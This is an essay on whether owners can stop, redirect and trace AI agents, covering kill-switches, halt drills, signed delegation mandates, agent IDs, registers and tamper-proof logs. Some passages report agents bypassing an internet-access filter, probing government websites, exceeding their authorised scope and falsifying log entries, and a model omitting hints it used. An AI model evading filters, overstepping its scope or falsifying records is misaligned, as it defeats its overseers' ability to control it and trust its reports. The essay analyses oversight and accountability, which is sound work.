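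Stopping the program did not undo the trades. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It survived by raising $400 million from investors in exchange for a stake of roughly 70 per cent. The existing shareholders kept all their shares, but those shares now represented less than a third of the company.

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, has required a broker to limit the price and size of orders and the total money at risk, and to block any order that would break those limits before it reaches an exchange. The broker must manage these controls itself, so that a customer's trading program can't switch them off, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought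 under the rule.

Since January 2018, European rules under MiFID II, a financial markets law, have required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every trading venue. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

Nobody can count the accidents that such rules have prevented, but a mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 illustrates how even imperfect controls can limit the damage. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A firm limit on order size would have blocked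 the whole order. Instead, the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading it to the end. The regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million.

### Why slower work is harder to halt

Trading is unusually well suited to emergency stops. A firm can know from second to second how many shares it holds and roughly what they are worth. A simple program can detect that an order for $444 billion is wrong, whoever placed it. The firm can cancel outstanding orders and usually sell any unwanted shares within days, even if at a loss.

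The $6,000 order for clamps would have been within any sensible limit on price or size. Once someone notices the problem, stopping the agents leaves much unfinished. Lorries are on the road, the company has paid deposits, and a builder expects timber on Thursday. No employee has read the forty negotiations in progress, so the company doesn't know what it has promised. Some agents, such as one that keeps a store of adhesives from freezing, shouldn't stop until something else takes over.

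A company whose AI system buys from suppliers needs to be able to stop it partly or completely. The company might first block orders to new suppliers, then all new orders, and finally payments, while employees take over deliveries already under way. The director could use the mildest step on weak evidence and save the full halt for an emergency.

Someone also has to decide when to use each step. A trading limit takes effect automatically, but for open-ended work a person usually has to interpret an ambiguous warning. OpenAI's staff faced such a warning during a cybersecurity test in June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and let the test continue.

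### The price of stopping

Halting AI agents is worthwhile if the harm this is likely to prevent exceeds the business lost. Suppose that stopping a company's purchasing and pricing agents for a day costs it $20,000 in lost margin. If four employees with telephones can serve as a fallback and save 60 per cent of that, the halt costs only $8,000. Suppose also that a warning has a one-in-ten chance of being right, in which case a day's halt would prevent $100,000 of damage. The halt then prevents $10,000 of damage on average, so the director should stop the agents only if the company has the fallback.

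But the fallback costs money even in years when nobody needs it. If training and keeping the four employees costs an extra $150,000 a year, and they save $12,000 on each day of a halt, the company would need more than twelve days of halts a year to recover the cost through sales. The fallback could also pay for itself if, once in twenty years, it made the director willing to stop the system in time to avoid a $3 million loss. A rival without a fallback would have lower costs in the other nineteen years.

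OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes halt work on its AI models despite heavy competition. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned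 for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer can halt its own systems, but weaker evidence about what other companies would do. OpenAI owned the models, employed the people who understood them, and was under intense public scrutiny after the intrusion. Anthropic, a leading rival, had also paused some of its riskier training that summer, which would have made it easier for OpenAI to wait. A training run is also easier to interrupt than a business, because developers save copies of the model and can resume from the last one. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than interrupting training, since customers could go to a competitor, but OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on 3 September.

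A wholesaler would find it harder to stop its AI agent, because if it stops buying for a day while its rivals carry on, some builders will go elsewhere and not return. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by halting trading for everyone at once. American exchanges suspend all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, as it did four times in March 2020, so no broker loses customers to another by obeying. A regulator could arrange a similar halt for AI agents that share a faulty model. But it would need to decide in advance what would trigger the halt, and there is no comparable index of whether agents are buying safe clamps.

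The dispersed shareholders of a large listed company would rarely decide whether to halt its AI agents. Calling a meeting takes weeks, and selling their shares leaves the agents running. A pension fund that owned part of every large wholesaler might want a halt more than any one director would, because customers who left one company during the halt would mostly go to another that the fund partly owned. The fund would still have to hear about the fault and persuade the board in time.

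### From basic income to owner-held switches

How much control people have over capital also depends on the form in which they receive its income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), who work at the AI research group Epoch AI, compare ways to share the income from machines if AGI leaves many people unable to earn a living. They set aside how the state raises the money and order the proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the capital itself.

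| Arrangement | What citizens receive | How they can influence the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They can't |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | They vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends, through the state | The state they elect also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders themselves |
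| Universal basic capital with switches | Shares in equipment, plus a device | They direct, shut down or destroy particular machines |

Philanthropy could in theory last if rich owners cooperated only with other owners who gave, but a single shock or renegotiation could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. With a basic income, citizens rely on their government's power to tax and regulate, which works only on companies that do business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund adds shareholder rights, so the state can vote and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens keep shareholder rights even if their government stops serving them.

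The order has exceptions. A democratic fund that votes a large block of shares may influence a company more than millions of citizens who each hold a few. Shares can also come without votes, or with unusual powers such as a veto for small shareholders.

The case for giving people control of capital, and not just a basic income, starts from the worry that the income might not last. States may have extended the vote and welfare partly because they needed educated workers, who could strike. If machines do all the work, the payments might continue only as long as the state and the companies choose. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Someone who wanted more security could also spend her basic income on voting shares or a family farm. They see three reasons the state might still provide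 control directly: people may save too little, a large fund may invest more cheaply, and widespread ownership may protect everyone from the political power of the richest. They compare this protection to the American Founders' view that widespread gun ownership protected people from oppression by the state.

Citizens with switches could stop production, as striking workers do, even after their labour had lost its value. Trammell and Ho present this as an extreme example of physical control, and they warn of "immense risks" if anyone implemented it badly for critical infrastructure.

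Suppose a million citizens each hold a switch that can shut down a power station, and each year one in 10,000 presses it by accident, in anger or under threat. The station would shut down 100 times a year. If each switch controlled only a millionth of the station's output, misuse would hardly matter, but a protest would need hundreds of thousands of people to act together. Organising them might be as hard as organising a strike. A design flaw in the switches could also let one attacker press them all.

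If a switch destroys the machinery, others might also doubt a citizen's threat to use it, because she lives off the income the machinery earns. A threat to shut it down temporarily is more credible because it would cost her only a few days' earnings.

Even the woman with the holding company, who already has every vote, could gain something from a switch. Her votes affect the machines only through a director and a chain of contracts, whereas a switch would act on the machines directly. But a switch fitted to equipment in her warehouses wouldn't stop her purchasing agents, because they run on the provider's computers.

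### Who else can stop a rented agent

Most deployers rent their agents, so other companies also have power over those agents. The provider can change or withdraw the model. Websites where the agents do business can block them, which may also prevent a deployer from switching to the agent it prefers.

Amazon has tried to block an AI assistant that can shop from within a customer's Amazon account. The assistant is part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter, citing the security of customers' accounts, and sued when Perplexity ignored it (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Perplexity said Amazon's real concern was that shoppers would see fewer advertisements. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from Amazon's systems. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), she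 relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a platform had revoked access that its users had allowed. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so the court held that the user was probably the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*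 (2026). It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent.

The ruling is narrow. An agent might fall outside it if the provider exercised more control or the provider's servers dealt directly with the website. The court left open claims for breach of contract and other civil wrongs, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling could even expose users to claims from Amazon if they are the ones who enter the website.

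In September, MediaPost reported that the full appeals court would not change the outcome (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, without asking a court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

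Amazon also filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed part of the complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The August ruling made it harder for Amazon to use the federal and Californian hacking laws against Perplexity, but it gave customers no right to bring an agent of their choice. Amazon could still block Muse without relying on either law.

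### Whether owners should have a right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the theory of residual control rights to the dispute over who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent to do things she may already do by hand. The right to use an agent, as they propose it, would be revocable and would never exceed the account holder's own permissions. The agent would act as her representative, not as a new account holder. The right would not allow the agent to get around security checks, ignore limits on how often it sends requests, or expose other people's data.

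In one economic model, a user, an AI agent's provider and a platform each invest before they know how they will share the gains. If the platform can exclude the agent later, it can demand a large part of those gains after the user and provider have invested. The user and provider foresee this and invest too little, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Zhang and Xu use a bargaining rule called the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the total, taken over every order in which the parties could join. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent that buys tools on Amazon would create $120,000 of value, but the woman's company and the provider must first spend $100,000 between them to set it up. If Amazon can veto the agent, nobody gains anything unless all three agree, so each gets $40,000. The company and the provider would together receive $80,000 after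 spending $100,000, so they don't build the agent, even though it would create $20,000 more than it costs.

Now suppose the company has a right to use the agent, and that it and the provider could make $90,000 even without Amazon's cooperation. Amazon then adds $30,000 only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its share falls to $10,000. The other two receive $110,000 between them and build the agent.

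An unconditional right also has a drawback, because the provider would not pay for all the harm its agent might do to Amazon, sellers and other customers. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation". A platform could exclude any agent that didn't meet standards for security, records, authorisation and revocation, but it could not refuse one that did merely for being automated. This arrangement did better than the two extremes in their simulations under the values they chose, though they say the simulations don't estimate what is at stake in any real dispute. A platform's control matters more where privacy and security are the main concerns, as on a social network. The certifier could also recreate the platform's veto by setting standards that only the largest providers could afford to meet.

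In this argument, the user and the provider are allies against the platform. An owner who wants to leave her provider needs other protection, such as a right to take her records with her.

### The duty of loyalty

*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) proposes something close to certified delegation in American law, with duties for the agent as well. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released the draft in June and introduced a bill on 21 July. Under the draft, users of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop or manage their accounts. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Platforms could charge reasonable fees for heavy use and refuse agents that failed security standards, but they would have to report each refusal, and the provider could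 appeal.

The draft would strengthen users' power to stop their agents by giving them an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and promptly notify the platform. The platform could then shut the agent out, so a user could stop a disobedient agent even if neither the agent nor its provider cooperated.

The agent would also owe its user a duty of loyalty like the one a trustee or lawyer owes. It could not benefit itself at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to be as careful as an ordinarily prudent person, keep records she could see, and get her specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. No contract could waive these duties. An agent that bought uncertified scaffolding clamps would probably breach its duties, because a buyer can reasonably expect scaffolding parts to be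 legal to sell, even if she never says so.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the draft aims to prevent "double agents", assistants that appear to serve the customer but serve the platform instead. Amazon's assistant Alexa, for example, would have to put a customer's interests ahead of Amazon's. Goodman traces the idea to a proposal by Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain that online platforms should owe their users duties like those a doctor owes patients. She warns that keeping agents faithful, and checking that they are, is technically very hard.

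The draft's wording may also need work. It forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense, but if a supplier paid a commission whenever a provider's agents chose that supplier's timber, the provider would receive the money, not the software. A court would probably apply the rule to the provider too, but the draft could name the provider explicitly. The same conflict arises when an owner asks her agent whether she should switch to a competitor's.

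Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or is tricked by something on a website. The bill also focuses on consumers, and the June draft doesn't define "user", so it is unclear whether the woman's company could rely on the bill when buying stock. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the other pending bills, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

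### Halt drills

An owner can test whether she can stop her agents by stopping them without warning. The woman could pick a working day at random and order a halt at 10.40 a.m. without telling the director beforehand. Someone outside the company would record when the last order and the last payment went through, how many sales the company lost by the next evening, and how many of the agents' promises the staff couldn't account for. He would also time the restart, because a company that can stop its agents quickly but needs two weeks to recover will hesitate to stop them again.

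A redirection drill could be less disruptive. She might tell the agents to buy nothing from a particular timber merchant for a week, then count the orders that broke the instruction and look for other changes she hadn't asked for. To test replacement, the company could run one warehouse on a second provider's agents all year. If it spends $400,000 a year on agents, sending a tenth of the work to a provider that charges 20 per cent more would add only $8,000, plus the staff time to manage both providers. Every few months it could move a second warehouse to that provider at a day's notice to check whether the warehouse's records transfer too.

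A few successful drills are only weak evidence that halts work reliably. If ten in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. After twenty, it could still be as high as 14 per cent. The company could get more evidence cheaply by halting one group of agents at a time, although these tests won't reveal problems that appear only when everything stops at once.

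Results from many companies would help settle the wider disagreement. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, halts should get more expensive as companies delegate more and forget how to do the work, and companies that keep a fallback should lose ground to those that don't. Someone who trusts ownership to keep owners in control should expect the cost to stay low wherever owners try to keep it low. If a day's halt cost the woman's company $8,000 this year and $80,000 five years later on the same sales, she would have lost much of her power to stop the agents, even if cancelling their credentials still took only a minute.

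## Can an opaque decision be traced to a person?

Stopping the AI agents doesn't help the builder whose scaffold collapsed. To know whom to sue, his lawyer has to find out who authorised the purchase of the clamps. She may also want to know why an agent chose clamps without safety certificates. Good records can show who authorised the purchase even if nobody ever learns why the agent made it.

Most of the legal claims about the clamps don't depend on the agent's reasons. The supplier's claim for payment depends on what the company let the agent do, and the builder's claim over defective goods depends on what the company sold him. To compare the purchase with one a careful human buyer would have made, a court needs to know only what the agent bought and what information it had. In a negligence claim against the director, the court examines the director's reasons.

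An explanation matters more when a company turns someone down. An American lender generally has to give a rejected applicant the main reasons. If the company's agents decide which builders can buy on credit, it can't just cite the model's output as the reason for a refusal. Crimes and some discrimination claims also depend on why someone acted. The company also benefits from an explanation, because without one it can't be sure it has fixed the fault.

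### What a mandate contains

A mandate is a verifiable record of who authorised an agent, to do what, within what limits and until when. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose building mandates on the protocols that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

The director first signs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who he is, and receives a digital token that identifies him. He then registers the purchasing agent, which gets its own token with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what the agent can and can't do. Finally, he issues a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where anyone can check whether he has revoked it. He signs this token with his private key. The supplier's computer can use the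 matching public key to confirm that the signature is his and that nobody has altered the token.

The scope is the hardest part to write. If it describes a task, such as "Keep the warehouses stocked", a computer can't easily tell whether a particular order falls within it. Ordinary software can enforce a scope that describes resources, such as "Use this account to buy from suppliers on this list". South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because they hold even if someone tricks the agent. An AI system could draft such rules from the director's plain English for him to correct and approve. A list of approved suppliers would have blocked the order for clamps, which came from a new supplier, even though nobody had thought about certificates, but it would also have blocked every good new supplier until a person approved it.

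The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, shows how a mandate works in a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, now continues the work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the director doesn't have to be present when the agent buys something. He reads his conditions on a screen that works without a language model and signs them as an "open" mandate, which includes the agent's public key.

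When the agent has found clamps, the supplier signs the contents of the basket. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate containing a hash of the basket, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The supplier's computer must check the basket against each of the director's conditions, again without a language model. A separate mandate covers the payment. The supplier and the payment processor each return a signed receipt, so the agent can't change the record of what it bought without detection.

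Developers can add new kinds of condition to the protocol, so the company could require a certificate number for every scaffolding part if its suppliers' systems could supply and check one. A dishonest supplier could invent a number, but he would have signed the basket containing it, which would help anyone who sued him.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of AP2, points out that signatures don't prevent mistakes or manipulation while the agent is deciding what to buy. They also don't settle who pays for a bad purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* promises only evidence that payment networks can use when they set liability rules.

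### One order, link by link

Large companies will probably divide a purchase among several agents. Suppose the order for clamps passed through a purchasing agent and three sub-agents, with a signed mandate at each link.

| Who signs | Who receives authority | What it may do | Limit | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Purchasing agent | Buy stock for every warehouse | $200,000 a day | 1 year |
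| Purchasing agent | First sub-agent | Buy scaffolding parts | $20,000 in total | 30 days |
| First sub-agent | Second sub-agent | Choose and order clamps | $8,000 in total | 7 days |
| Second sub-agent | Third sub-agent | Pay for one order from one supplier | $6,000 | 1 hour |

The builder's lawyer starts with the payment, finds the third sub-agent's signature and follows the mandates up to the director. This might take her a few minutes. She still doesn't know why the second sub-agent chose those clamps, but she knows that the director authorised stock purchases and that every later step stayed within the limits.

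The woman who owns the company doesn't appear in the table, because she never signed a mandate for an agent. She appointed the director, and company law lets him act for the company. To trace the purchase to her, the lawyer needs a record of who owns the shares. In the United States this may be the hardest record to find, because in March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring companies formed there to report their owners to it.

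*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common sign-in standard, has rules for chains like this one. The computer that receives a request must check the whole chain, and no agent may pass on more authority than it has. Someone also has to keep a running total, or the first sub-agent could turn its $20,000 into ten mandates for $8,000 each.

Suppose the second sub-agent gives the third a password instead of signing a mandate for it. If the supplier's computer requires a complete chain, it rejects the order and no harm follows. If it accepts the password, the records show that the second sub-agent paid, but not whether the third sub-agent, another copy or a thief used the password. The $6,000 limit and the one-hour expiry also no longer apply, because the missing mandate would have set them.

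The company might still have to pay the supplier, since the order came from its account. But it could plausibly claim that someone stole the password, and the supplier would have trouble proving otherwise. An unsigned link therefore helps whoever wants to deny responsibility, so a careless company has little reason to fix it.

A gap at the top is more serious. If the director never signed the first mandate, the three mandates below it can all be valid and still trace back only to a machine's key. The lawyer would then have to rely on other evidence, such as who pays the provider's bill.

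A decision can be hard to trace when an agent uses a person's password or other credentials. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth, the protocol many websites use to let one program act in a person's account, assumes that a human gives consent and that authority passes only once. Companies that use OAuth unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a permanent key with very broad powers. Either way, the records no longer distinguish the agent from the person. AP2 doesn't solve this yet, because version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

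Long chains also need very reliable signatures. If each of four links independently has a 99 per cent chance of being valid, about 96 per cent of chains are complete. A company whose agents make 30,000 decisions a day would have nearly 1,200 broken chains daily. If each link had a 99.9 per cent chance, it would have about 120.

A mandate shows where authority came from, but an investigator may also need to know which running copy of a model used that authority. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposing an ID for each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up that plane's maintenance history. An ID could link to past incidents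 and to the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

In an example from Chan and colleagues, a criminal tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the same person through internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. A user could also break the link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand.

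### The agent register and the independent log

Companies can't trace the actions of AI agents they don't know they have. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, and about four in five had no procedure for shutting down old agents. They warn that the figures are rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

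They point out that an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it has left, and that it stores the instruction without the purpose. An agent set up to buy extra timber before a strike might still be buying it a year later. They therefore want a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal register of companies that provide certain agents, whereas the register they propose would list each of a company's own agents.

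Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the register to a power of attorney, which lets one person manage another's affairs. A power of attorney must be in writing, name the person who receives the power, set limits and be revocable. They claim that the control people give AI agents today meets none of these conditions. That is too strong for a company that uses signed mandates, which are written, limited and revocable. But unlike a human attorney, an AI agent that abuses its power can't be taken to court as a defendant. Under an English lasting power of attorney, the attorney also generally can't delegate his decisions, while AI agents may do this many times an hour.

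The register lists what an agent may do, and a log records what it did. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that the agent must never write its own log. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified entries in some of the records of their July break-in. It is safer to send every order, message and payment through separate software that writes the log and that the agent can't change. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that deleting a line breaks the sequence. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also recommend logging every handoff between agents.

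The company could still tamper with such a log, and after an accident it might want to. The supplier's signed receipts are better evidence because someone with different interests keeps them, but they cover only the purchase. A message from one sub-agent telling another to ignore certificates would exist only in the company's records.

Managers seem to want these tools. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and drew on a survey of 370 executives. Just over 76 per cent of the executives rated clear audit trails as critical or highly critical, and almost all the specialists wanted to begin with an inventory of agents. Elsayed and Jones describe a shift from understanding how a model reaches its outputs to controlling how an agent acts. They work for Credo AI, which sells software for this purpose. The survey measured what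 executives said they needed, so it doesn't show that audit trails help anyone find the responsible person.

### What regulators require

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on tracing decisions made by "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

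These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Probably none of the three articles would cover the agent that bought the clamps, because buying inventory isn't on the list of high-risk uses. They probably would cover an agent that decided whether to give a self-employed builder credit, since the list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The Act classifies systems by the kind of decision they make about people, so a purchase that later injures someone doesn't fit the scheme well.

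Six months is also short for this purpose. If the clamps sat in a warehouse for four months and the scaffold collapsed three months after the sale, a company that kept its logs for the minimum period would have deleted the record of the purchase. A court can order a company to preserve evidence, but only once someone knows there is a dispute. The company would do better to keep purchasing records for as long as anyone can sue over the goods.

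In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers ordinary business agents. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. It also recommends giving agents identities linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and warns that people who oversee reliable systems may come to trust them too much. The framework is voluntary, but a court might treat widely accepted guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

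In the United States, work on agent identity is mostly about technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on identity for software and AI agents. According to *AI Identity*, the project has identified the lack of a standard format for chains of delegation as an obstacle to companies adopting agents. Until there is one, a supplier's computer that uses another format may be unable to read a mandate from the woman's company.

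### What an explanation after the fact can prove

The director could ask the purchasing agent why it bought the clamps. It might answer that the price was low and that the instruction didn't mention certificates. That answer is sensible, but the agent could have produced it by working out what would sound reasonable, as anyone reading the file could.

Reasoning that an agent recorded before it acted is better evidence, because it was written before anything had gone wrong. Some of the specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued these records highly for showing the steps an agent took to reach a decision. But the records can omit something that influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of the cases in which it had used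 one. Newer models may leave out less, but a court would need evidence about the particular model that bought the clamps.

Experiments can prove more than the agent's own account can. Suppose the provider still has the same version of the model, and the company has kept everything the agent read. An expert reruns the purchase 100 times, and the agent buys the clamps in 90 of them. She then adds a line to the instruction saying that scaffolding parts need a certificate, and the agent buys the clamps in only 3 of 100 runs. The agent very probably bought the clamps originally because the instruction lacked that line.

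The expert still can't say what happened inside the model on the day, but a civil court usually needs to decide only what was more likely than not. Her result would be good evidence that a better instruction would have prevented the purchase. It wouldn't prove that the director was careless to leave the line out, because that depends on what a reasonable director would have foreseen.

She couldn't do any of this if the provider had retired the model or the company hadn't kept the supplier's web page as the agent saw it. A company that rents its agents would therefore need a contract requiring the provider to keep old versions available for testing. Providers may resist, because storing and running them costs money and the test results might be used against them in court.

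### When secrecy helps the company

Cofone and Strandburg think much opacity is deliberate. They suggest using the pattern of a system's mistakes to decide when to doubt a firm's reasons for secrecy. Publishing error rates doesn't reveal how the system works, so keeping its workings secret is a weak excuse for withholding them.

Suppose one of the company's agents handles refund claims. An auditor checks a sample and finds that the agent rejects 12 per cent of valid claims but pays only 1 per cent of invalid ones. The wrongful rejections save the company money at its customers' expense. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, this imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, as would large differences between social groups. The company could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. If it failed, it might have to show more of the system's design to a regulator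 or court, though not necessarily to competitors.

This works for decisions that an agent makes thousands of times. It would do little for the builder, because one order for clamps has no error rate. Checking all the company's purchases from new suppliers might reveal a pattern, but someone would first have to pay for the check.

European law already allows judges to examine secret evidence without making it public. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found she might not be able to pay. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to understand the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit company claimed the information was a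 trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

### Blame without power

A company can comply with a rule that requires a human overseer by naming a junior clerk. When something goes wrong, everyone above her can point to her name in the record. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even though she had little control over what the technology did.

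A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly illustrates the danger. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of probation. Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could have braked, so she had some control. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

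The clerk who approves 900 orders in an eight-hour day has 32 seconds for each, which is too little time to look up a certificate. A court that asked only who approved the clamps would trace the decision to her, and it would reach the director only if it also asked who decided how many orders she should approve. Article 26 could help her because it requires an overseer to have competence, training and authority, which makes her lack of authority the deployer's failure.

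Rosenbacke and colleagues try to avoid the problem by requiring more than a name. Their record also shows who supplied the evidence, who objected before the decision and whether anyone could still stop it. The person who objects must not depend on the decision for pay or promotion. They would judge whether the named person decided reasonably on the evidence, whatever the outcome, and they think the number of decisions that changed after an objection says more about control than the number of halts. If the clerk has queried 200 orders in a year and the director has never changed one, her approval is a formality. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they disclose.)

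They also warn that a record alone isn't accountability. If the company has no money and no court or regulator can make the director do anything, the builder gets only a name and an explanation.

### What tracing costs

A mandate can reveal more than its owner would like. If a supplier learns that an agent may spend $8,000 on clamps, it has no reason to offer them for $6,000. AP2 therefore shows the supplier the conditions on the goods and sends the budget to the companies that handle the payment. But the protocol also lets a supplier process its own payments, in which case it might see both.

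IDs that last for months could let companies follow an agent from one website to another, much as cookies let advertisers follow people. Chan and colleagues warn that advertisers or political campaigns could learn a lot about a user this way, then try to influence her through her agent. A government could force a deployer to reveal who is behind an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. An innocent person whose agent's ID was linked to a crime might find it hard to prove that someone else had used it.

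Compulsory IDs might also shut out people who run open-source agents on their own computers, because they would have no deployer to issue one. They would have to rent an agent from a large company or lose access to services that require an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. That would let small users keep their access, but a certificate that anyone can get automatically may reveal little about who is behind the agent.

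For these reasons Chan and colleagues favour limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. A bank might slow down requests from agents without IDs instead of refusing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded in a November update that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. In a limited trial, the woman's company might require signed chains only for orders above $5,000. It would then need to watch for agents that split a $6,000 order in two to avoid the requirement.

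A register is also of little use if nobody checks it. Since 2016, Britain has required companies to name the people who control them, but for years the registrar had little power to verify the entries, and some people filed obviously false ones. Compulsory identity checks for directors and controlling owners began only in November 2025. A register of agents could go wrong more easily, because agents come and go much faster than companies. An entry might name an employee who has left, or give a purpose so vague that it rules nothing out.

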